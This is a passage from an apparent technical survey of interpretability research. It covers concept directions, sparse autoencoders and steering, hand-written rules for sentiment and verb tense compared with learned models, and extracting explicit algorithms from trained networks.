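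That restriction excludes many concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no matching pair of words, and that one pair can represent several concepts at once. For example, Park and colleagues used "bad" and "terrible" as a common word and a rarer synonym, but the two also differ in strength of sentiment. Lee and colleagues add that the definition does not naturally cover features without an opposite, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to some of these features, such as whether a text is about an animal.

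*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more damaging objection that the right angles in both papers occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. As with tense and aspect, a value near zero is weak evidence that two concepts are separate, since random directions would also produce it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nevertheless interprets such values as approximate separability between languages. The groups of related concepts in LLaMA-2 are better evidence that the measure reflects meaning, because random directions would not produce them.

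### Four concepts at once

The practical test is to change one concept and measure the effect on the others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with tense (past or present), voice (active or passive), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They wrote a grammar whose rules are labelled for all four concepts and used it to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled present, active, positive and science.

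The grammar let the researchers control how strongly two concepts were correlated, with no correlation by default. To link positive sentiment with science, they included more positive sentences among those about science, raising the correlation in steps from 0 to 1. The test sentences stayed uncorrelated, so a method that had confused "positive" with "science" would do worse on them. In a second series, they linked the past tense to the passive voice.

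They used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared linear probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder:

- ReLU autoencoders, the original design, which set negative strengths to zero.
- Top-K autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries.
- SpaDE, which allows for more varied arrangements of concepts.
- Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of activations.
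- Public autoencoders that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

For each value of each concept, such as "past" or "positive", the researchers picked the dictionary entry that correlated most strongly with it. Probes clearly outperformed these entries until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9, when the probes' performance dropped sharply. Sparse shift autoencoders were among the best unsupervised methods, and their performance stayed stable even when "positive" and "science" always occurred together. The public autoencoders did about as well as the best ones trained on the grammar's sentences, and were much better at finding the past tense, especially in Gemma.

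Two further scores show why single entries fell short of the probes. Disentanglement is 1 if an entry helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness is 1 if only one entry helps predict a concept and 0 if all entries help equally. The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement but low on completeness, so most entries were specific to one concept, but each concept was spread over many entries. Probes restricted to a limited number of entries generally stopped improving much after about ten, but with ReLU autoencoders they were still improving at 50.

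### What steering one feature does to the rest

Judging by these scores, steering one entry should change one concept, perhaps weakly. Mueller and colleagues tested this by setting the best entry for each value to five times its highest observed strength. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. The selectivity of an entry is

selectivity = effect on its own value / total effect on the values of other concepts

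With a correlation of 0.1 in the training data, the averages were:

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Steering with an entry for the past tense should leave nine values of other concepts unchanged. At a selectivity of 0.29, the total effect on those nine is about 3.4 times the effect on the past tense, or an average of 0.38 times for each. At 0.84, the average is 0.13 times. Steering therefore usually changed the target most, but the side effects were large. Some entries were much more selective than the average, so selective control is possible for some concepts. Raising the correlation to 0.9 did not consistently reduce selectivity. For Top-K autoencoders, selectivity fell in Pythia but rose in Gemma.

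To test whether the features interfere with each other inside the network, the researchers steered two at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case, so the features did not interact. Yet each feature still changed several concepts. Two invented scores, 3x₁ and 3x₂ + x₁, show how this can happen. The effects of changing x₁ and x₂ add up, but changing x₁ affects both scores. Showing that two features occupy separate parts of activation space therefore does not show that they control separate parts of the output.

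The evidence that side effects exist is stronger than the evidence for their exact size. Five times the highest observed strength is far outside the normal range, and a weaker push might be more selective. The models are small, the sentences come from a narrow grammar, and the effects were measured with probes, not by judging finished texts. The researchers did print a few texts, including one in which they steered Gemma towards science after "Once upon a time" and it wrote about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder.

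### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call it feature splitting when an autoencoder spreads one concept over several entries. For example, an autoencoder might have separate entries for praise of films, food and people, but none for praise in general. Disentanglement can then be high, because each entry is specific to favourable text, while completeness is low, because no single entry covers all praise. Steering with the food entry would make a text more favourable, but might also add a mention of a restaurant.

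Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an autoencoder has an entry for the past tense, (1, 0), that is active on "walked", "smiled" and thousands of other verbs. The word "was" also has its own direction, (0, 1), so its activation is (1, 1). Using an entry for each direction requires a total strength of 2, while a special entry for "was", pointing along (0.71, 0.71), requires only 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the special entry, which absorbs the past tense, and the general entry is inactive on "was".

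Checking only the words that activate the past-tense entry would reveal no problem, since they are all past forms. To find the gap, one has to start from all the past forms and look for those the entry misses. The gap also affects interventions, because ablating the general entry would leave the past tense of "was" intact. Absorption can happen whenever one feature implies another, as "was" implies the past tense.

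### Autoencoders against simpler methods

These defects would matter less if autoencoders worked better than the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from existing labels for dictionary entries. For each concept, GPT-4o mini helped produce 144 training examples and a test set that included misleading texts, such as ones that used a related word in a different sense.

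The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the models answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed them towards a concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is zero if any of them is zero. The table averages the results over both models:

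| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining with a few added parameters) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, entry chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

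Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering. ReFT-r1, a new method that trains one direction for both detecting and steering a concept, came closest among the methods that add a direction. The difference of means beat autoencoders in only 58.7 per cent of the steering comparisons.

The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the autoencoders. We would expect this from the distinction between word and context directions, though that theory covers only the last layer. In the CausalGym experiments, the probe did well because the researchers swapped values between real sentences instead of adding a fixed vector. The detection scores are also less impressive given that counting words, which requires no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914.

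Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' failure to bad labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract meanings. The table supports this for detection, since choosing the entry with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the same change did not improve steering. This may be because the entries that detect a concept hardly overlap with those that control it in the output, a 2025 finding by Dana Arad and colleagues that Mueller and colleagues cite. When Mueller and colleagues chose entries by their estimated effect on the output, steering became stronger but slightly less selective.

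Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend autoencoders by relabelling their entries. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball", and matched entries to the tags they best predicted. They kept up to 50 matches for each forum and repeated the AxBench test on the larger Gemma model. The original autoencoder entries scored 0.14 to 0.19 on this model, while relabelled entries from several forums came close to LoRA's score of about 0.6. Prompting still scored higher. Selecting entries for their effect on the output added little, contrary to what Arad's finding would suggest, so entries chosen mainly for detection could steer well.

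This is good evidence that some entries have the effects their labels describe. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders can compete in general, because the two tests used different concepts. AxBench fixed its list of concepts before the comparison, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only those with a well-matched entry. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that theirs were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a controlled form of damage to the model, more useful for checking a label than for controlling a product.

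Neither study measured whether pushing a model towards one concept also changed others. An answer could get full marks for mentioning baseball even if the push had also changed its tense from present to past.

### Every autoencoder assumes a geometry

The results also depend on the type of autoencoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each design can isolate only concepts with a certain arrangement in activation space. An entry in a ReLU autoencoder is active when

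w·x + c > 0

This condition picks out everything on one side of a flat boundary. The autoencoders in AxBench use JumpReLU, which adds a minimum strength but still picks out everything on one side of a flat boundary. If unfavourable, neutral and favourable sentences lie in that order along a line, one such boundary can separate either end from the rest but cannot isolate the neutral sentences.

In a Top-K autoencoder, whether an entry is active depends on the values of the other entries, so the boundary between active and inactive can be more complicated. The design works for concepts that differ in angle, but it uses the same number of entries for every activation. It therefore suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions, but the days of the week need a plane because they form a circle, while other concepts need only a line.

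Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle both complications, and it found concepts that the other designs missed. But it was not among the best performers in the tests with tense, voice, sentiment and domain, so a more flexible design is not better for every concept. A missing entry for neutral sentiment might therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

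### Words bound to roles

All these methods look for a concept's direction without accounting for what the concept applies to. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) argues that a sum of concept vectors is too simple for language. If "actor" is (1, 0) and "chef" is (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1) for both "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor".

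They propose that models bind each word, or filler, to a role such as subject or object. The formula, which goes back to earlier work on tensor product representations, is

h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. If we leave out the verb and use (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the object role, the first sentence becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), so the model's vectors now show who sees whom.

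To test the formula, Zhang and McCoy generated sentences of this form from 77 occupations and five verbs. They recorded the activation at the full stop in three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and fitted the vectors for fillers and roles, followed by a linear transformation. The formula explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in each of these models, and more than 90 per cent in three other models designed to represent whole sentences.

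The formula also explains why simpler methods work. Replacing "actor" with "chef" as the subject adds (−1, 0, 1, 0) whatever the object is, which accounts for the old word-vector analogies. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the word in each role, which is what a probe does. Zhang and McCoy built analogies and probes directly from the fitted formula, and they worked about as well as standard ones.

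On this account, a concept can be separate from others and still lack a single direction. Replacing "actor" with "chef" as the object adds (0, −1, 0, 1), which is at right angles to the change for the subject. An intervention that works on one role might have no effect on the other. Similarly, Claude's vectors for the same emotion in the current speaker and in the other person are nearly perpendicular. If sentiment is also bound to roles, steering a whole dialogue towards "favourable" with one direction might change the wrong speaker's attitude. The evidence for such binding in ordinary text is limited, because every test sentence had the same structure and the researchers supplied the roles.

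## How well do hand-written rules detect sentiment and tense?

Programmers have tried to write explicit algorithms that detect sentiment and tense, and have had much more success with verb forms than with anything else. An explicit algorithm here means a program or finite list of rules that people can read and that computes the concept from text without a trained network. Writing one would be simpler than finding the concept inside a network, which takes labelled data, access to the activations and careful controls.

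### A sentiment program in a few lines

The simplest sentiment program counts words. This one also has a rule for negation:

```
favourable   = good, great, excellent, brilliant, enjoyed, loved
unfavourable = bad, terrible, awful, boring, hated
negations    = not, never, no

score = 0
for each word in the text:
    value = +1 if favourable, -1 if unfavourable, otherwise 0
    if any of the three words before it is a negation:
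        value = -value
    score = score + value

above 0: favourable        below 0: unfavourable
```

Running it by hand on five invented sentences gives these results:

| Text | Score | Answer | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The acting is great and I enjoyed the ending. | 1 + 1 = 2 | Favourable | Yes |
| The plot is not bad at all. | −(−1) = 1 | Favourable | Yes |
| The best thing about this film is that the popcorn was good. | 1 | Favourable | No |
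| Great, another two hours of my life that I will never get back. | 1 | Favourable | No |
| The cast is excellent and the idea is brilliant, but the film is terrible. | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | Favourable | No |

The error in the last sentence is easy to fix by giving more weight to whatever follows "but". The other two are harder, because recognising the faint praise requires knowing that popcorn is not part of a film, and recognising the sarcasm requires knowing that people don't like losing two hours of their lives. Rules can also cause new errors. The negation rule gets "not bad" right, but it classifies "not only good but original" as unfavourable because "not" is two words before "good".

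### Word lists against learned classifiers

Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, compared classifiers that learn from examples with word lists chosen by people. They used 1,400 film reviews from an internet newsgroup, half of them favourable. Two computer science students each listed words they thought would indicate a favourable or unfavourable review, such as "dazzling" and "hideous", and a program counted these words in each review. The researchers then made a third list after briefly looking at the word counts in all the reviews, including the test reviews.

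The learned classifiers started from 16,165 words and recorded only whether each one was present in a review. Naive Bayes, for example, chooses the class c with the highest value of

P(c) × Π P(word | c)

where the probabilities come from counts in the training reviews. The other two methods, maximum entropy and the support vector machine, learn a weight for each word.

| Method | Accuracy | Ties |
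| --- | --- | --- |
| First student's list (10 words) | 58% | 75% |
| Second student's list (17 words) | 64% | 39% |
| Researchers' list (14 items) | 69% | 16% |
| Maximum entropy | 80.4% | – |
| Naive Bayes | 81.0% | – |
| Support vector machine | 82.9% | – |

The first student's list did badly mainly because most reviews contained none of its words. The researchers broke ties in whichever way gave the highest accuracy, so they got at least half of the ties right. Ties therefore contributed at least 37.5 of the list's 58 percentage points of accuracy. The remaining 20.5 points at most came from the quarter of reviews without ties, so the list's accuracy on those reviews was at most 82 per cent. The same calculation gives at most 73 per cent for each of the other two lists, which covered more reviews but with less reliable words.

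People also overlooked useful words, such as "still" and the question mark, which were both on the third list. Question marks turn up in complaints like "What was the director thinking?", and "still" turns up in grudging praise. Almost all the words the students chose were adjectives. Classifiers restricted to the 2,633 adjectives in the data reached only 75 to 78 per cent, while those using the 2,633 most frequent words of any kind reached 80 to 81 per cent. Letting a learning algorithm set the weights for the students' words did not help, so the choice of words seems to have been the main problem.

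Even the best classifier got about one review in six wrong. Pang and colleagues had marked every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, but this made almost no difference. They suspect many errors come from reviews that set up an expectation and then reverse it. One reviewer praises the plot, the actors and the supporting cast of a Sylvester Stallone film, then ends with "However, it can't hold up". A rule for "but" and "however" would not catch this, because no obviously unfavourable word follows.

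Film reviews may be especially hard to classify, since a favourable review of a war film may well be full of words for terrible things. Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), scored phrases by how much more strongly they were associated with the word "excellent" than with "poor", and averaged the scores over each review. This method, which needs no labelled reviews, was right for 84 per cent of car reviews but only 66 per cent of film reviews.

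### VADER

The best-known rule system for sentiment is VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed for social media. They had ten people rate over 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to 4, then kept the roughly 7,500 on which the raters agreed well enough and whose average rating was not zero. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1, "horrible" −2.5 and the emoticon ":(" −2.2.

Five rules adjust these scores. Exclamation marks, capital letters and words like "extremely" strengthen a sentiment, by amounts that the researchers measured in an experiment with human raters. For instance, one exclamation mark adds 0.29 and capitals add 0.73. A negation in the three words before an emotive word reverses it, which the researchers say catches nearly 90 per cent of reversals. The fifth rule halves the sentiment before "but" and increases the sentiment after it by half. "The food here is great,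 but the service is horrible" therefore comes to

3.1 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 1.5 = −2.2

On 4,200 tweets, VADER had an F1 score of 0.96, while individual human raters scored 0.84. The higher score does not mean that VADER understands tweets better than people do, because the correct answer for each tweet was the average rating of 20 people, and any one person's ratings will scatter around that average. VADER's word scores are themselves averages of ratings from people asked to guess what most others would choose. The five rules contributed less than the word list. Adding them to various word lists and learned classifiers raised F1 by an average of only 2.1 per cent.

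VADER works less well when a text conveys emotion without using emotive words. The test set *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) includes texts that describe emotional situations without any words for emotions. VADER's scores for these texts differed only modestly from its scores for matched neutral ones. It also gave distinctive scores to some neutral texts with technical vocabulary, because words such as "error" and "block" are marked as emotive in its word list.

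Language models do better on difficult texts of this kind. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (Li, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2025) compared them with older methods on 400 posts from two forums for people with lung conditions, which five experts had labelled positive, neutral or negative. Language models such as GPT-4.1 were right 81 to 89 per cent of the time, and older methods 48 to 72 per cent. The lower range includes results from VADER, two other word-list programs and several versions of BioBERT, a small medical language model. The BioBERT versions had learned sentiment from tweets, which put them at a disadvantage on forum posts.

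The experts had written a codebook that defined each label and explained how to label ambiguous or mixed posts, and the researchers included its definitions and rules in the language models' prompts. People can thus write useful rules for sentiment, as long as whoever applies them already understands the text.

### Readable weights that nobody wrote

Between hand-written lists and neural networks there are classifiers whose weights come from training but remain open to inspection. Suvanto (2025), in *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes one that computes

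s = α + Σ wᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often a word or short phrase occurs in a review, wᵢ is its learned weight and α is a constant. The review counts as favourable if s is at least 0. A 2024 version of the classifier distinguished transcribed speech from written text with 95.3 per cent accuracy.

For sentiment, the classifier learned from 20,000 IMDB film reviews and correctly classified 89.5 per cent of 25,000 others. After Suvanto added weights learned from about 25 million Rotten Tomatoes reviews, accuracy rose to 92.5 per cent, about the same as the 92.3 per cent that the OpenAI researchers got from their single sentiment neuron. Published results for neural methods range from 86.0 to 96.5 per cent. An estimated 2.9 per cent of the test labels are wrong, so a perfect reader would score only about 97 per cent, and the best neural methods are close to that. A comparison with current language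 models would be hard to interpret because, as Suvanto warns, their training data may include the test reviews.

This is a strong result for a weighted sum, but it does not give people a rule for sentiment. Anyone can look up individual weights, such as 1.06 for "great" and −1.56 for "terrible", but the classifier's accuracy depends on a very large number of them, many for phrases that no one would think to list. The classifier got one favourable review wrong because a single sentence about poor camera work outweighed everything else. The extra training data corrected this by softening the weights. Suvanto also tried giving less weight to sentences that only describe the plot, but this brought little or no improvement.

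### A rule for English verb forms

English verb forms are much easier to describe. Four rules cover all twelve combinations of tense and aspect, and the passive as well:

1. The first verb gives the tense. "Will" means future, a past form such as "walked", "was" or "had" means past, and a present form means present.
2. A form of "have" followed by a past participle means perfect.
3. A form of "be" followed by an "-ing" form means progressive.
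4. A form of "be" followed by a past participle means passive.

In "she will have been walking", "will" marks the future, "have been" the perfect and "been walking" the progressive. A rule-based program also needs a short table of irregular verbs. One standard list of 4,253 English verbs contains only 218 irregular ones.

Some forms are ambiguous without context, such as "cut" and "she'd" ("she had" or "she would"). The program must also find the verbs that belong together, even when other words come between them, as in "It will, I hope, be examined".

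Ramm, Loáiciga and colleagues (2017), in *Annotating tense, mood and voice for English, French and German*, built a tool that handles such interruptions. A parser first works out which words depend on which, and about 32 hand-written rules for English then assign the labels. The researchers checked 151 English verb groups from European Parliament debates. The tool labelled tense, including aspect, correctly in 81.5 per cent of them, and labelled tense, mood and voice all correctly in 76.8 per cent.

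This is lower than one might expect from four tidy rules, though with such a small sample the figure for tense could easily be off by 6 points. Ramm and colleagues attribute only 23 per cent of the English errors to the parser, so their rules probably caused many of the others. The probes that Klerings and colleagues trained on Llama scored 0.93 on the twelve forms, but most of the training sentences had only one verb.

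Programs can fail even to recognise a verb. Suvanto tested five programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, on sentences chosen to be difficult. In "then the telephone rang", two of the five labelled "rang" as a noun, so a tense rule that relied on them would find no verb. Suvanto then generated correction rules automatically from the mistakes. Such rules may fix few errors in new sentences. They raised one program's accuracy from 52 to 83 per cent on the sentences that had supplied the rules, but only from 46 to 50 per cent on a separate set.

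### The past-tense debate

Long before language models, researchers debated whether rules or networks better explain how people form the English past tense. The regular ending follows a simple rule. It sounds like "id" after t or d ("patted"), like "t" after other voiceless consonants ("sacked"), and like "d" everywhere else ("sagged"). Irregular verbs such as "go" and "sing" do not follow this rule.

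In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a small network that learned to form the past tense of both regular and irregular verbs from examples, without explicit rules. It represented each word as an unordered set of three-sound pieces, so "cat" became "#ca", "cat" and "at#", where # marks the edge of the word. It then broke each piece into features of its sounds.

*Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) recounts Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's influential 1988 critique of a neural network that produced the past tense of verbs. Pinker and Prince pointed out that "slit" and "silt" have no three-sound pieces in common, while "algal" and "algalgal", two different words in the Australian language Oykangand, have exactly the same ones. They estimated that the network preferred the correct past form for only about 67 per cent of verbs. It also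 produced blends like "ated", which children rarely produce. Pinker and Prince proposed that people use a rule for regular verbs and look up irregular ones in memory.

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the test with a modern recurrent network that processes sounds in order. They compared it with the Minimal Generalization Learner, a program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that derives explicit rules from examples. Both learned from about 80 per cent of 4,039 verbs. The accuracies on verbs held back for testing were:

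| Method | All verbs | Regular | Irregular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 95.1% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| Rule learner | 94.5% | 100% | 0% |

The overall difference amounts to two or three verbs and is not statistically significant. The network did better on irregular verbs. It had learned nearly all those in its training data, whereas the rule learner gave even those a regular ending. Most of the unseen irregular verbs it got right were easy extensions of known ones, such as "retell". A rule combined with a lookup table would get every listed verb right, so the rule learner's failure does not show that the past tense is hard to program.

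The old objection about accuracy no longer holds, but it is doubtful that the network behaves like people. To test this, researchers use invented verbs such as "rife", whose past tense could be "rifed" or "rofe". Kirov and Cotterell found that their network's preferences matched people's slightly better than the rule learner's did. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same design 20 times from different random starting values. For regular forms, the correlation with people's answers varied from 0.15 to 0.56, which puts Kirov and Cotterell's result of 0.48 towards the top. The older rule-based model matched people best on six of eight measures.

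Corkery and colleagues also plotted one of their networks' internal vectors for individual sounds. The sounds formed three groups according to whether the regular ending after them is "id", "t" or "d". The only exception was "h", which never ends an English word. The network had learned the distinctions in the textbook rule without anyone programming them.

Studies of newer models have not settled the debate. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-J on invented adjectives such as "pepulative", which could become "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness". It argues that the model generalises by analogy with known words, but notes that regular classes of adjectives can't show whether the model uses rules or analogies, because both predict the same answers for them. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern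 Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports that transformers learned an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs but did not extend it to invented verbs the way 107 native speakers had.

### When the form and the time disagree

As Huddleston's examples show, a program that identifies every verb form correctly may still get the time of the event wrong. In 1947, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed describing tenses with three times: the time of speech (S), the time of the event (E) and a reference time (R) from which the speaker views the event. In "When I arrived, she had left", my arrival is the reference time. With < for "before", some English forms come out like this:

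| Sentence | Order of times |
| --- | --- |
| She had left. | E < R < S |
| She left. | E = R < S |
| She has left. | E < R = S |
| She will have left. | S < R and E < R |

The last form doesn't determine the order of E and S, because "She will have left by noon" can be true even if she has already gone.

A program could use a table like this to turn a verb form into a time, but it would misjudge sentences such as these:

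| Sentence | Time according to the form | Actual time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If she left tomorrow, we would miss her. | Past | Future, imagined |
| The train leaves at noon. (said at breakfast) | Present | Future |
| So yesterday this man walks into my office. | Present | Past |

The third sentence uses the narrative present, which speakers use to make a story more vivid. Ramm and colleagues recognise that a verb's form can differ from the time it refers to, as in "He is leaving at noon", but their tool labels only the form.

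Extra rules for words like "tomorrow" and "yesterday" would correct the first and third sentences, but such clues are often missing. "If she left, she took her keys" is about the past, but "If she left, she would take her keys" may be about an imagined future, so the program has to check the verb in the other clause. Even that is not enough, because the sentence with "would" can also describe a past habit. "The train leaves at noon" can refer to today's train or to the daily timetable, and only the surrounding conversation shows which.

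These examples don't measure how often a program that relies on verb form would fail. In news reports or parliamentary debates, verb form probably matches the time of the event in most cases. Language models are not fully reliable either, and Llama often treated an unfinished gazebo as built. But adding rules helps less with identifying the time of an event than with identifying verb form. Verb forms are a small, closed set, and a programmer can usually trace an error to a missing rule or a mislabelled word. The time of an event, like a reviewer's opinion, can depend on anything in the text or on what the reader already knows, and nobody has written rules that cover all of that.

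## Can the rules be read out of a trained model?

People who can't write down the rules for recognising sentiment or the time of an event might still be able to copy them from a network that has learned to recognise both. Researchers have extracted complete algorithms from small networks that add numbers, sort lists or match brackets, but they have extracted only partial rules from networks that process language, and those rules are less accurate than the networks.

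### Adding on a clock

The best-known success is with modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock when five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task, with a prime number in place of 12. Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm one of them used by examining its weights.

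The network treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine is 270 degrees and five is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. To add two angles x and y, the network stores their cosines and sines and combines them with the formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

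The model then scores each possible answer, with angle z, as cos(x + y − z), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

A single dial separates neighbouring answers poorly. If the right answer is two o'clock, it scores 1, while one o'clock and three o'clock both score cos 30° = 0.87. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies. On a second dial where each hour is 150 degrees, the right answer still scores 1, but its two neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour.

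*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these transformers used three to eight frequencies and that ablation experiments supported the explanation. It also cites later work in which different training settings led to different algorithms for the same task. Networks develop such algorithms during training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that the transformers first memorised their training examples and only later learned to add numbers they had not seen.

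Modular multiplication looked much messier, because nearly every frequency seemed to matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used mathematics suited to addition. With a method suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out. The network converts each number into a discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. So a network can seem to lack a short algorithm when researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Mathematicians already had the right terms for multiplication, but nobody has found equivalent ones for sentiment, and researchers disagree about whether they exist.

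### From a network to a program

Nanda's analysis took human time and ingenuity. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the process for small recurrent networks. They assembled 62 tasks on lists of numbers, keeping only those that a network could learn perfectly. For each task, their method looks for the smallest network that succeeds, simplifies its weights and sorts its internal states into a finite set. It then searches for the simplest formulas that produce the next state and the output. For 32 of the 62 tasks, the method produced a Python program that was always right in testing.

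The network for adding binary numbers had four groups of states, enough to record two bits. One bit was the digit to output and the other was the carry. With the variables renamed, the core of the extracted program is:

```
digit = carry XOR x XOR y
carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0
```

Here x and y are the next digits of the two numbers, and XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is column addition, as taught in school, but in binary. The researchers then proved that the program is correct for all binary numbers, which testing alone could not have shown.

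The method assumes that a network moves between a limited number of distinct states. It failed on tasks such as finding the most frequent number in a list, where the network tracked a continuous quantity. It may also fail on sentiment, because a model that weighs praise against criticism probably keeps something like a running total.

Transformers need a different method because they have no single running state. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate them into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. "Select" scores how relevant earlier tokens are, "aggregate" averages information from them according to those scores, and element-wise operations do the work of the feed-forward layers. The method has three steps:

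1. **Translate.** The researchers rewrite the whole transformer as a program, with a separate variable for every path that information can take. The program's output matches the model's exactly, provided that a fixed linear formula can replace layer normalisation, the operation that rescales activations.
2. **Prune.** They remove as many lines as they can while the program still gives the same answers as the model for at least 90 per cent of inputs.
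3. **Simplify.** Where possible, they replace the remaining learned numbers with standard operations from a library, such as "select the previous token".

Pruning can greatly shorten the extracted program. A four-layer model that had learned to find the most frequent token in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, only three of which were necessary. A one-layer model for the same task became a 56-line program, which pruning reduced to an equivalent three-line program.

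Another model had learned which symbols can come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. With simplified notation, its program is:

```
shares = aggregate(token)
scores = elementwise(shares)
logits = project(scores)
output = sigmoid(logits)
```

The first line calculates what share of the string so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts every string. The second applies a learned function to these shares, the third passes the result on unchanged, and the fourth turns it into a yes or no for each symbol. After "(()(", the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share represents one bracket, and the current depth is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 2. The learned function follows three rules:

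- An opening bracket can come next if opening − closing < 4 × marker.
- A closing bracket can come next if opening > closing.
- The string can end if opening = closing.

In the example, either bracket can follow, but the string can't end yet. None of these rules appears in the extracted program. The researchers had to infer them from what the learned function returned for sample inputs, which was feasible because the function took only three inputs.

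Huang and colleagues trained their models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. The method worked for eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting numbers and copying a string without repeated tokens. It failed for binary addition, for copying strings with many repetitions, and for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is even. None of the models for these three tasks generalized to longer strings. A short program can compute parity, so the failure suggests that the model had not learned one.

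The method also worked for 9 of 17 artificial languages. Five of the eight failures involved models that could handle longer strings. One of these models had learned brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the rules for depth four would make them work for depth three. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a task has no short program.

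Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be rewritten as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied, but they think it may contain small programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying strings without repetitions works like the induction heads in real language models, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

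### Phrase rules from sentiment networks

An early attempt to extract rules for sentiment used recurrent networks that learned from labelled reviews. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, split the network's score for each class into one factor per word:

exp(score) = β₁ × β₂ × … × β_T

A factor above 1 means the word raised the score. Their best method also accounted for the network gradually forgetting earlier words. They averaged the factors over every occurrence of a phrase of up to five words, then ranked the phrases by how strongly they favoured one class over the other. The resulting classifier works down this list until it finds a phrase that occurs in the review, then returns the class that phrase favours and ignores the rest of the review.

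| | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Extracted rules | 86.5% | 76.2% |

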